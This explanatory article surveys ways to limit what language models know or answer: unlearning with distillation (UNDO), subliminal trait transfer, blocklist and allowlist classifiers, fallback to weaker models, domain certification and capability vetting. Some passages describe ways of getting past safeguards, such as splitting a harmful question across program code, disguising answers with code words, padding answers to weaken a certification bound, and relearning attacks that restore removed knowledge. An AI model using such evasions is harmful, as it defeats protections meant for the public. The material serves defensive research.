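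Before the attack, the two students gave practically the same outputs, so a test such as WMDP-Bio could not have shown a difference between them. A developer has to try to restore a skill to find out whether it is gone.

### Unlearning the teacher first

A developer who had a clean model would just use it, so Lee and colleagues replaced the clean teacher with a model they had put through ordinary unlearning (gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU). They then distilled this teacher into a randomly initialised student with the same architecture.

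The students relearned the removed skills much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. How slowly they relearned depended on how well the unlearning had worked. In arithmetic, maximum entropy left the teacher with about 80% accuracy on the wanted problems and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. RMU left it with 62% and 6.8%, and the RMU student relearned faster than the maximum entropy student.

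The developer has to label very little text, because the examples for unlearning amount to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Filtering, by contrast, requires a decision about every document. This advantage is smaller where an automatic filter works well and takes little compute, as in *Deep Ignorance*, but it could matter more for a subject that classifiers often miss.

Distillation can work as an allowlist, but this version is a blocklist because the forget set specifies what to remove from the teacher. The student then learns from the teacher's predictions on all the original training text, including the Korean. The unlearned teacher's predictions on Korean text were uninformative, so the student learned little from them. But the teacher would pass on its knowledge of any hazard missing from the forget set.

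### Starting from a damaged copy

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the unlearned teacher:

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_teacher + αβN

Here θ stands for the weights and N for random values like those that initialize a new network. The number α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old model to destroy, and β controls the size of the noise. If a weight is 0.50, the random value is 0.20, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the student's weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20, or about 0.21. When α is 0, the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and when α and β are both 1, it is a new random network.

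Distillation then repairs the damage. In the Korean and arithmetic experiments, it continued until the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted skills or had gone through the training data once. The researchers scored the protection as

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where P is a model's performance on the removed skill after a relearning attack. A score of 0 means no improvement over unlearning alone, and 1 means as much resistance as perfect filtering.

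A higher α gave more protection but required more training. For Korean, even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. The value of β mattered much less. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of filtering and retraining with 60% to 80% of the compute.

That saving may be smaller than it sounds, because the researchers measured compute in training steps. Each distillation step also requires running the teacher, which adds about two operations per parameter and token to the usual six. By that estimate, 60% to 80% of the steps would take about 80% to 107% of the operations. The stronger economic argument is that many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so they could add unlearning before that step at little extra cost.

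### Results on hazardous knowledge

UNDO was less impressive on WMDP. Lee and colleagues applied RMU or maximum entropy to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, then used UNDO with α = 0.25 and β = 0. They tried seven relearning attacks, which used different mixtures and formats of text, and reported the most effective one for each model. UNDO consistently slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge.

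But the model's score on MMLU exam questions fell from 55% to 49%, and other unlearning methods offered a similar balance between safety and general knowledge. Damaging the old weights more should have given more protection, but the researchers couldn't repair the extra damage. At an α of 0.35, the repaired model scored 37% on MMLU, and at 0.6 it scored 25%, which is no better than guessing.

The researchers attribute this to too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion that Google used to pretrain Gemma. With α at 0.6, the smaller models needed about 35% of their pretraining data in the language setting and 20% in arithmetic. The same shares for Gemma would be 700 billion and 400 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what the researchers used.

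A company with the original data and enough computing power might well do better, but the experiment doesn't show this. The finding that UNDO can match filtering comes from tests on Korean and arithmetic, which are much easier to separate from the wanted skills than weapons biology is from medicine. The attack on the Korean models also used only about 8 million tokens, far fewer than the attack in *Deep Ignorance*.

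### Showing the student only approved prompts

The medical company could turn distillation into an allowlist by restricting the prompts instead of using a forget set. It would give the teacher only medical questions and ordinary conversation, then train a randomly initialized student on the teacher's outputs.

Experiments with image classifiers suggest that distilling only the wanted behaviour would still pass on some of the rest. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) distilled a network that recognises handwritten digits into a smaller "student" network, leaving every 3 out of the student's training examples. The student still recognised about 87% of the 3s in the test. It missed most of the others because its bias for "3", a single number that makes that answer more or less likely, was too low. When the researchers raised that number, the student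 recognised 98.6% of the 3s.

They also trained a student on only 7s and 8s. After a similar correction, it misclassified just 13.2% of test images covering all ten digits.

The students could do this because a teacher's probabilities contain more than its chosen answer. A teacher may be almost certain that an image is a 2 but give one 2 a chance of one in a million of being a 3, and another 2 a chance of one in a billion. Over many images, these small differences describe what a 3 looks like. Hinton and colleagues made the differences easier to learn from by raising the temperature T in

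pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the network's raw score for answer i. If two scores differ by 14, the higher one is about 1.2 million times as likely at the normal temperature of 1, but only twice as likely at 20.

Later experiments found the same kind of leak. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022), a teacher learned from plain, coloured and otherwise altered digits. Students that received only the plain digits also became better at recognising the altered ones. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) reports similar transfer from subjects missing from a student's training data, but this knowledge is often fragile when the student later learns from other teachers.

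A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including those in the names of toxins. If a medical text describes the symptoms of a patient who has inhaled something, the teacher's probabilities may indicate which chemicals cause them, even if the text names none. A student trained this way on only approved English text would probably learn very little Korean, but it could learn considerably more about poisons from approved medical text, because medicine and toxicology are so closely related.

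Arbitrary facts can also leak. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), a GPT-2 teacher memorised random pairings of token sequences and labels. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for some of the sequences did better than expected on the others, even though there was no pattern it could use to infer their labels.

However, distillation seems to transfer long exact passages poorly. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found 1,955 passages that a teacher could reproduce but an ordinarily trained model of the student's size could not. The student could reproduce only 18 of them, even though all three models had trained on the same text. Distillation may therefore be better at keeping a long genetic sequence out of the student than at keeping out a general understanding of how viruses spread.

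The company could reduce the leak by deleting the probabilities of hazardous words before training, but it would need a blocklist. It could also use hard distillation, which hides all the probabilities. Borkar and colleagues found, though, that hard distillation passed on 2.7 times as many of the teacher's own memorised passages as soft distillation did.

Choosing only approved prompts also sacrifices some wanted abilities. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) points out that distillation constrains only what the developer observes and tests. A student model trained for medicine could match its teacher on an exam and still be worse at noticing that a patient has misunderstood a dose. The prompts also have to cover ordinary language, as an approved corpus must.

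### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher's outputs can also carry information that no human reader would find. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. They gave a teacher a preference for an animal, such as owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on them. The student then preferred the same animal. According to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with independent starting weights and attributed the effect to a shared starting point.

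A simplified version of the explanation goes as follows. Suppose that fine-tuning changed the teacher's weights by a small amount d, and that the student still has the weights from before the change. On any input, their outputs differ by about Jd, where J records how much each output changes with each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

step = η JᵀJd

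where η is the learning rate. The part of this step that points towards the teacher is proportional to η‖Jd‖², which is never negative. Whatever the input is about, copying the teacher's output tends to pull the student towards the teacher's weights, and other changes from the fine-tuning can come along. If the student starts from unrelated weights, the argument no longer applies.

A teacher model can pass on skills as well as harmless preferences, such as a liking for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher to count letters in a list of words. They then had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests and removed anything about counting letters or spelling. A student with the same original weights learned from the written answers alone, and its counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The teacher scored 95.2%, so the student gained almost half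 of the teacher's improvement.

They also tested a skill the student lacked entirely, predicting the outputs of a small random network. The teacher explained 92% of the variation in those outputs. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to the network's real inputs and outputs. A student trained with hard distillation explained none.

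The letter-counting skill did not pass to a student from a different model family. That student scored 9.5%, about the same as before, although direct training on the task raised its score to 80.9%.

### What this means for random and partly noised students

Tang and colleagues found that subliminal learning doesn't require shared starting weights, so giving a student random weights may not protect it. They fine-tuned students on numbers from teachers that had an animal preference, using many combinations of training settings, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no such preference. The table shows the results for small Pythia models.

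| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Different starting weights made the transfer much weaker but did not eliminate it. In a simpler setting with handwritten digits, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) also found in *Learning Through Noise* that transfer did not require closely matched starting weights. It depended on whether the teacher and student had compatible output heads, the final parts of a network that produce its answers.

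With soft distillation, Tang and colleagues saw no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's weights. But much of the transfer came through the probabilities of animal names, and it dropped sharply when they removed 43 such tokens from the loss. This looks more like the leak in the digit experiments than a hidden signal, and random starting weights don't prevent that kind of leak.

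All of these students were already pretrained, whereas a new student starts with no knowledge of language. Tang and colleagues also tried soft distillation with students taken from early in pretraining. A student taken at step 2,000 of 143,000 acquired almost nothing from fully trained teachers, but one taken at step 4,000 could acquire the preference. A randomly initialised student would probably acquire little at first, then more as distillation taught it language.

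The experiment by Lee and colleagues is still the best evidence for random students, because a relearning attack should reveal hidden knowledge of Korean regardless of how the student acquired it. Their random students relearned Korean almost as slowly as models that had never learned it. But their teachers had already unlearned Korean. An allowlist version would use a teacher whose hazardous knowledge was fully active, and nobody would have trained it to unlearn hazards that were missing from every list.

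The risk is probably greater for partly noised students. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, UNDO keeps 0.4 of each old weight and adds 0.06 of a random value. If the old weight and the random value are similar in size, the part kept is nearly seven times as large as the noise. In the WMDP experiments, β was 0, so UNDO added no noise. It only shrank every weight to 75% of its old value, so the student started with the teacher's pattern intact.

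Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added the same random noise to a teacher and its student, and the animal preference transferred 1.9 times as strongly in one model and 1.3 times as strongly in another. This is indirect evidence that the signal travels through accidental features that both networks share. UNDO adds noise only to the student, which should weaken the match between the two networks, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

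Subliminal learning can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of a small set of added ones, and that changing the system prompt often removed it. But Tang and colleagues produced it with full fine-tuning, so a developer shouldn't count on full fine-tuning to prevent it.

The safest version for the medical company would combine both kinds of list. The company would unlearn the known hazards in the teacher, then distil the teacher on approved prompts into a student with new random weights. To test whether this also leaves out unlisted hazards, the company could keep one known hazard off the forget set and out of the prompts, then measure how quickly the finished student learns it compared with a model that never had such a teacher.

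## Restricting a deployed model to listed tasks

A company that rents access to another firm's model can't change its training data or weights, but it can control which requests reach the model and which answers reach users. The firm that runs the model has the same controls and usually uses them to enforce a blocklist.

### Screening for named hazards

Most developers start with refusal training. They fine-tune a model on dangerous requests paired with refusals, or train it to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. The model then refuses requests that resemble those examples and answers everything else, which leaves it open to jailbreaks.

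Some developers therefore add separate classifiers that can stop an answer even when the model is willing to give it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described such a system at Anthropic, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They built it in four steps:

1. Write a constitution, here a set of plain-language rules that name restricted and permitted content.
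2. Have a language model write requests and answers that fit each rule.
3. Vary these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and disguising them with known jailbreak techniques.
4. Fine-tune one classifier to judge requests and another to judge answers, adding ordinary harmless text so that they learn what to let through.

The answer classifier gives a new score after every token and cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold.

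For chemical weapons, the restricted content includes how to purify restricted chemicals, and the permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found the permitted categories essential for limiting false refusals. The system also allows questions that neither list mentions, such as one about French contract law, so listing permitted categories doesn't make it an allowlist.

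They offered up to $15,000 to people who could get an early version to answer ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak (one method that works on nearly every question in a subject) that got all ten answers in even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

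### Cheaper screening

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two ways around the earlier design. A user could scatter pieces of a harmful question through a harmless computer program and ask the model to reassemble them. A user could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer classifier couldn't interpret it without seeing the request.

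Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one disguise and to 49% under another. The second result is more worrying, because it suggests attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

The new design has a single classifier that reads each answer together with its request. To save computing, a linear probe checks all traffic first and passes only about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. The probe is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, which the model computes anyway.

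| System | Computing, relative to the older classifiers | Serious vulnerabilities per million test requests | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

The last vulnerability rate is based on one success in about 198,000 attempts, so the true rate could be several times higher. The reduction in computing is much more certain. If the older classifiers added about as much computing as Sharma and colleagues measured, the new ones would increase the computing needed to run the model by less than 1%.

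A narrow blocklist that refuses one request in 2,000 inconveniences almost no users. It refuses so few requests because it covers a very small part of what people ask about, and it doesn't screen for hazards outside that part. When somebody discovers a new hazard, though, the developer can add a rule and retrain the classifier without changing the main model. For a danger like mirror bacteria, that would be much faster than filtering the data and repeating pretraining.

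### Sending requests to a weaker model

Anthropic used a much broader blocklist for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to collect answers for training a rival model. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers any request they flag, and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

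Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow selection of bioweapons questions and was no longer certain that this was enough. It was concerned about well-resourced attackers, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapists use to deliver genes. Models of Fable 5's class did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. A blocklist of dangerous facts would probably miss an ability like this, because the ability seems to come from general biological reasoning.

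At launch, Fable 5 therefore passed almost every biology question to the weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company spent the following weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail. The new version, released in August, cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. The change would have helped an assistant for patients much more than a drug discovery tool.

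Within biology, this looks more like an allowlist than a blocklist, because Anthropic excluded nearly the whole subject and then described the uses to allow. Outside the flagged subjects, everything is still allowed by default. A developer can combine the two defaults this way, using the stricter one only where an unlisted hazard would be most dangerous.

The fallback makes this practical, because a false alarm gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of none. It also makes the protection depend on the weaker model. By August, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback, and developers have to check each replacement for the abilities they are trying to withhold.

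Cybersecurity restrictions have been harder to narrow. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 in June after a US government directive. When it brought the model back, it acknowledged that a new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. On its help pages, Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates even on routine security tasks.

The broad blocklist also did not rule out jailbreaks. More than 1,000 hours of paid attempts produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible and aims to make jailbreaking slow and difficult enough that jailbreaks can be detected before anyone uses them widely.

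### Training a model to stay on task

The medical company could instead name the tasks its assistant should perform and have it refuse the rest. Yunis and colleagues compared several ways to do this:

- A system prompt, meaning written instructions that name the accepted tasks.
- Fine-tuning the model to answer accepted requests and to write "I cannot answer that" in reply to rejected ones.
- Preference training on the same pairs of answers.
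- Circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of the rejected examples.
- A probe, here a small network that reads the model's internal activity and decides whether to accept the request.

They tested these on Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, in two settings. In the first, the model had to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarising, and the rejected examples were mathematics and simulated program runs. In the second, they swapped the two groups. They then tried kinds of request that were in neither group. The table gives the percentage of requests the model refused, which should be low for wanted requests and high for unseen ones.

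| Method | Language tasks accepted: wanted | Language tasks accepted: unseen | Mathematics and programs accepted: wanted | Mathematics and programs accepted: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10 | 42 | 16 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 28 | 0 | 52 |
| Preference training | 1 | 54 | 1 | 78 |
| Circuit breaking | 10 | 79 | 16 | 96 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breaking | 7 | 54 | 26 | 64 |
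| Probe | 19 | 91 | 4 | 93 |

Every method except the system prompt refused at least 95% of requests of the kinds used as rejected examples. In the language setting, fine-tuning's refusal rate fell from 95% to 28%, which shows that the model could recognise mathematics and program runs but hadn't learned to refuse everything off the list.

With circuit breaking, the model refused as many requests for accepted tasks as it did with the system prompt alone. This is probably because the researchers kept the system prompt in place for every method, and circuit breaking preserves the model's behaviour on accepted tasks. Fine-tuning corrected most of those refusals.

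These results come from an early and fairly small model. Current models follow written instructions much better, so they would probably refuse more than 42% with a system prompt alone. The weakness on unseen requests could still matter, because an attacker will look for requests that resemble none of the examples.

### The variety of rejected examples

Yunis and colleagues also varied how many kinds of rejected task the model trained on. Circuit breaking generalised better than fine-tuning when there were only a few kinds, but fine-tuning became much stronger when there were many. The number of examples mattered less, and most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples.

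To find out why, they compared the model's internal representations before and after training. Fine-tuning and preference training had changed them only near the end of a prompt, whereas circuit breaking had changed them throughout. The researchers suggest this is also why circuit breaking held up better against prompts written to defeat it. But it was difficult to tune, and small changes in training length could ruin it. They therefore recommend fine-tuning or a probe to anyone who can collect varied examples.

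In the table, the setting that accepted mathematics had six kinds of rejected task instead of two, and every trained method refused more unseen requests there. The unseen requests seem to have been the same in both settings, a mixture of question answering and everyday requests. Having more kinds of rejected task may explain only part of the improvement, because everyday requests resemble mathematics problems less than they resemble language tasks.

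The developer therefore has to describe a good deal of what it doesn't want. That is still much easier than writing a blocklist of hazards, because the rejected examples don't have to be dangerous. The medical company could collect recipes, poems and tax questions without knowing anything about weapons.

Requests close to medicine are more difficult. A model that has learned to refuse poems may still answer a question about concentrating a pesticide, which shares much of its vocabulary with a question about pesticide poisoning. The company would have to think of such cases and add them. Yunis and colleagues found that a model could learn fairly fine distinctions, such as summarising news but no other text, so the boundary doesn't have to be crude. However, none of their unseen requests tested hazardous knowledge.

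### Both kinds of list on the same requests

*Persona Guardrail* (2026), by Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues at Uber, makes the most direct comparison of the two kinds of list. The system it describes protects Uber's customer-facing assistants. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, receives the list in its prompt, checks each request before it reaches the assistant, and outputs a single token, allow or block. It checks the assistant's replies the same way.

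The comparison used descriptions of four assistants, for office work, workplace chat, banking and travel, and 2,180 labelled messages. Some messages were legitimate, some were attacks, such as attempts to send money to an unauthorised account, and some were harmless but off topic. The hardest off-topic messages were legitimate requests meant for a different assistant, such as a banking request sent to the travel assistant. All figures in the table are percentages.

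| What the classifier received | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Off-topic messages caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 85.7 | 92.6 | 57.3 | 3.7 |
| Allowlist | 93.2 | 96.8 | 83.3 | 3.7 |
| Allowlist, revised once | 95.9 | 97.0 | 93.5 | 3.6 |
| Blocklist | 71.2 | 87.2 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 94.9 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 8.2 |

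The test favours the allowlist, because Pal and colleagues based the labels on the same allowlist they gave the classifier. The blocklist mainly described attacks, so it had little chance of catching an ordinary banking question sent to a travel assistant. The result for attacks is fairer to the blocklist. The gap there is much smaller, but the allowlist still caught more attacks than a list written to describe them.

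The researchers read the classifier's mistakes and tightened the wording of the permitted tasks. The share of off-topic messages the classifier caught then rose by about ten percentage points, which suggests that an allowlist lets some of these messages through because its task descriptions are vague, and that this is easy to fix.

The off-topic results also give a rough idea of what happens to hazards that nobody listed. Suppose such hazards behaved like these off-topic messages, known hazards behaved like the attacks, and the developer knew of 80% of all hazards. The blocklist would then leave about 27% of hazards, and the revised allowlist, with a scope containing 6% of hazards, would leave about 9.5%. Both figures are higher than in the earlier invented example, but the revised allowlist would still leave about a third as many hazards as the blocklist.

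Pal and colleagues conclude that adding a blocklist to the revised allowlist isn't worthwhile, because accuracy falls by a point. But accuracy treats a blocked customer and a successful attack as equally bad. Adding the blocklist cut the share of unwanted messages approved from 4.7% to 2.0% and raised the share of legitimate messages blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. If a share s of all messages is unwanted, the combination is better when one missed message is worse than one false block by a factor of more than

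(8.2 − 3.6) / (4.7 − 2.0) × (1 − s) / s

If 1% of messages are unwanted, that factor is about 170. A travel company would probably leave the blocklist out, but a developer worried about weapons should probably include it.

In Pal and colleagues' test, an allowlist alone blocked fewer legitimate requests than the blocklist did. They had expected it to block too many, since nobody can list every way a customer might ask for something. In practice, they also keep the list up to date. A language model drafts it from the assistant's code and product documents. The system then runs on real traffic without blocking anything, and the team adds legitimate requests that the draft missed. People review each change before it takes effect. In production, the system blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate requests and allows fewer than 2% of unwanted ones.

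The classifier that checks requests against the list matters as much as the list itself. In a comparison of models for one assistant, a classifier with 3 billion parameters approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, while the chosen model approved at least 99%. But the chosen model also let through 15% of a general set of attacks, twice as many as some of the alternatives.

### Limiting off-topic answers with a small medical model

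The methods so far have test results but no guarantee, so a new jailbreak might defeat any of them. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method with a mathematical limit that holds for every possible prompt.

It uses a large general model and a small guide model, which the developer trains from scratch on text from the permitted subject only. For the medical company, it would work like this:

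1. The large model writes an answer to the user's request.
2. The guide calculates how likely it would be to write the same answer, without seeing the request.
3. If the large model finds the answer far more likely than the guide does, the system discards it.
4. The large model tries again, up to T times, and the system then declines to answer.

The system accepts an answer y of N tokens to a prompt x only if

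L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

where L is the probability from the large model, G is the probability from the guide, and k sets how much disagreement to tolerate. In one attempt, the chance of both writing and accepting y therefore can't exceed the right-hand side. With up to T attempts, it can't exceed

2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The prompt x doesn't appear in this limit. Even if a jailbreak makes the large model more likely to give an answer, it can't raise that answer's probability under a guide that doesn't take the prompt as input.

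Suppose k is 5, T is 1 and an answer has 20 tokens. If the answer is about tax fraud and the guide gives each token a chance of 1 in 1,024, the limit is 2^(100 − 200), or about 1 in 10^30. If the answer is medical and the guide gives each token a chance of 1 in 16, the limit is 2^(100 − 80), which is more than 1 and so doesn't restrict the answer.

The guide can be small because it only has to judge text, not write useful answers. Emde and colleagues used one with 184 million parameters, trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers, to check the output of Llama-3-8B. The guide is in effect a tiny model trained on an approved corpus, and its training needs no rejected examples. The researchers did use off-topic examples to set how strict the system should be.

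A stricter limit also discards more good answers. On a set of medical research questions, the unrestricted model scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% when each off-topic answer in the test set had at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being produced, and to 47.7% when the limit was 1 in 10 billion.

The guarantee applies only to each exact answer separately. The same instructions for tax fraud can be worded in a huge number of ways, so even if each wording has a chance below 1 in 10 billion, the system could still have a high chance of giving one of them. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the limits over all off-topic answers isn't feasible.

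The limit is also weak for long answers. In the invented example, a user could ask for 200 tokens of ordinary medical text followed by the 20 tokens on tax fraud. The limit for the whole answer would be 2^(1,100 − 1,000), which is no restriction. Checking short passages separately would probably help. Emde and colleagues discuss a related attack, in which the user asks the model to repeat a string to which the guide assigns a high probability.

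The guide also can't detect whether an answer fits the question. A guide for tax advice would accept "once a year" as a reply to a question about tax returns, but it would also accept it as a reply to a question about showering, where it is bad advice. Dual-use knowledge would be a more serious problem for a medical guide, which would assign fairly high probability to text about viral vectors or toxic doses because medical papers contain plenty of both.

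### Lowering the rank of a model's weights

All these filters leave the model's full abilities in place. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) follows the security principle of least privilege and tries to give each request only as much of the model as it needs.

A layer of a language model multiplies a list of numbers by a large grid of weights, W. The researchers replace W with the product of two smaller grids, B and A, and add a setting g:

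W(g) = B_g A_g = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Here bᵢ is the i-th column of B and aᵢ is the i-th row of A. Each product bᵢaᵢ is one component of the layer. At the highest setting of g, the layer uses every component and the model works about as well as before. Lowering g drops components from the end of the sum. This reduces the layer's rank, which is the number of independent components, so the layer can produce fewer different results. Because the developer can raise g again for the next request, one copy of the model can serve people with different levels of access.

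Cutting components from an ordinary model ruins it, so the method fine-tunes the model at both full rank and a randomly chosen lower rank in every training step. This puts the most generally useful components first.

Lowering the rank mostly removed the ability to solve harder problems. On a test of whether one string of letters contains another, a model with half a billion parameters scored almost 100% with all 896 components and 78% with 56, when it could still solve the easy cases but not the hard ones.

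A task's difficulty is a poor guide to its danger. A short poison recipe may be easy to recall, while a proof in pure mathematics is hard but harmless. Rauba and colleagues state that they don't assume any particular rank corresponds to any particular ability.

The researchers could suppress only the subjects they named. They searched for combinations of layers and ranks that lowered exam scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, while keeping scores in other named subjects. This is a blocklist with a retain set, so it gives no assurance about subjects on neither list. The models had about a billion parameters or fewer, and chemistry exam scores are a poor measure of knowledge about weapons.

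One experiment suggests that low rank removes an ability instead of hiding it. The researchers told a model to refuse to say whether brackets in a string were balanced. A probe could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity at high rank, but not at low rank. However, the full weights stay on the server, and the researchers warn that adaptive prompting or fine-tuning might recover suppressed abilities.

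The system also needs a rule for choosing g. In their tests, the most efficient rule started low and raised the rank whenever the model was uncertain of its answer. This rule uses less of the model's capability on easy requests, but it would allow more capability for a difficult question about weapons than for an easy question about headaches. For safety, the rule would have to depend on the subject of the request or on who is asking.

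### Access for trusted users

A developer can use an allowlist of people, giving approved users more access to the model and everyone else the restricted version. This helps with dual-use knowledge, because a gene therapist and a weapons maker may ask the same question but usually have different employers and past work.

Anthropic and OpenAI both limit some models and capabilities to selected users. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic first gave it to organisations that defend important software. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals safeguards that allow more biology work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organisations worldwide have had access to GPT‑Rosalind, a specialised model, since September 2026. For biology work on its general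 models, OpenAI asks applicants about their organisation and what they plan to do.

Vetting has drawbacks that a classifier's refusal rate doesn't measure. A student or a small laboratory may have a legitimate need but no institution to vouch for them. An approved user may be dishonest or lose control of their account, so approval works best with monitoring. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

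When a developer lifts the safeguards for approved users, the public's model still contains the dangerous knowledge, and a jailbreak can expose it. Developers can avoid this by giving the public a model without that knowledge, as Li and colleagues suggested for unlearning, or by keeping the knowledge in modules that they switch on only for some users, as Roland and colleagues tested.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues suggested keeping the knowledge outside the model. The developer would filter dual-use biology from the training data, put it in a restricted database, and let only trusted users' assistants search it. A filtered model can still use hazardous text in its prompt, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering, but this proposal relies on it.

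A database is also easier to manage than weights. The operator can give a gene therapist the documents on viral vectors but not those on toxins, record what each user retrieves, and withdraw a document as soon as someone recognises it as dangerous. A developer could publish the filtered model's weights and keep the database private.

The arrangement would probably work better for facts than for skills. A filtered model might look up the properties of a virus and still reason about them badly, because it never learned the surrounding biology. The restriction also protects only information that outsiders can't find elsewhere. Anyone who has the published papers can paste them into the prompt, so the database would be most useful for unpublished results.

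## Measuring the hazards left and the abilities lost

After applying either kind of list, a developer still has to find out whether it worked. Casper's 2023 proposal for scoping included eight criteria for judging a method, and its running example was a model that should be no use to a bioterrorist. The criteria suit both kinds of list because they concern what the finished model can do, not how the developer made it. The medical company could turn them into tests as follows.

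| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| Works in ordinary use | Ask plain questions about the hazard |
| Works in unusual use | Ask them again in another format, or in a language with little text online |
| Resists jailbreaks | Add prompts written to get around refusals |
| Resists fine-tuning | Fine-tune on hazardous text, then separately on harmless text |
| Resists learning from the prompt | Supply the source text with the question |
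| Holds no hidden knowledge | Train a probe to read answers from the model's internal activity |
| Beats a simple baseline | Compare with an unrestricted model told to act as if it knew nothing of the subject |
| Has few side effects | Test neighbouring subjects, distant subjects and the requests of legitimate users |

The company can run these tests roughly in order of cost, starting with the cheapest. If a model answers plain questions about nerve agents, it has failed, and the company doesn't need to fine-tune it to test it further.

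All of these tests require a named hazard, so none directly measures protection against unanticipated failures, which was Casper's main reason for scoping. The plan therefore needs a ninth test, in which the developer deliberately leaves a known hazard off the list.

### How a multiple-choice test misleads

Tests that ask plain questions about biology usually use WMDP-Bio, whose scores are easy to misread. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They also gave three language models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%.

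They made two stricter versions. The first drops the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without reading them, leaving 868. In the second, the model rates each answer without seeing the others. This version has 1,076 questions because it excludes those with answers that make no sense alone, such as "Both A and C".

| Questions | No filter | Stronger filter | Weaker filter |
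|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 guessable ones | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The remaining 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |

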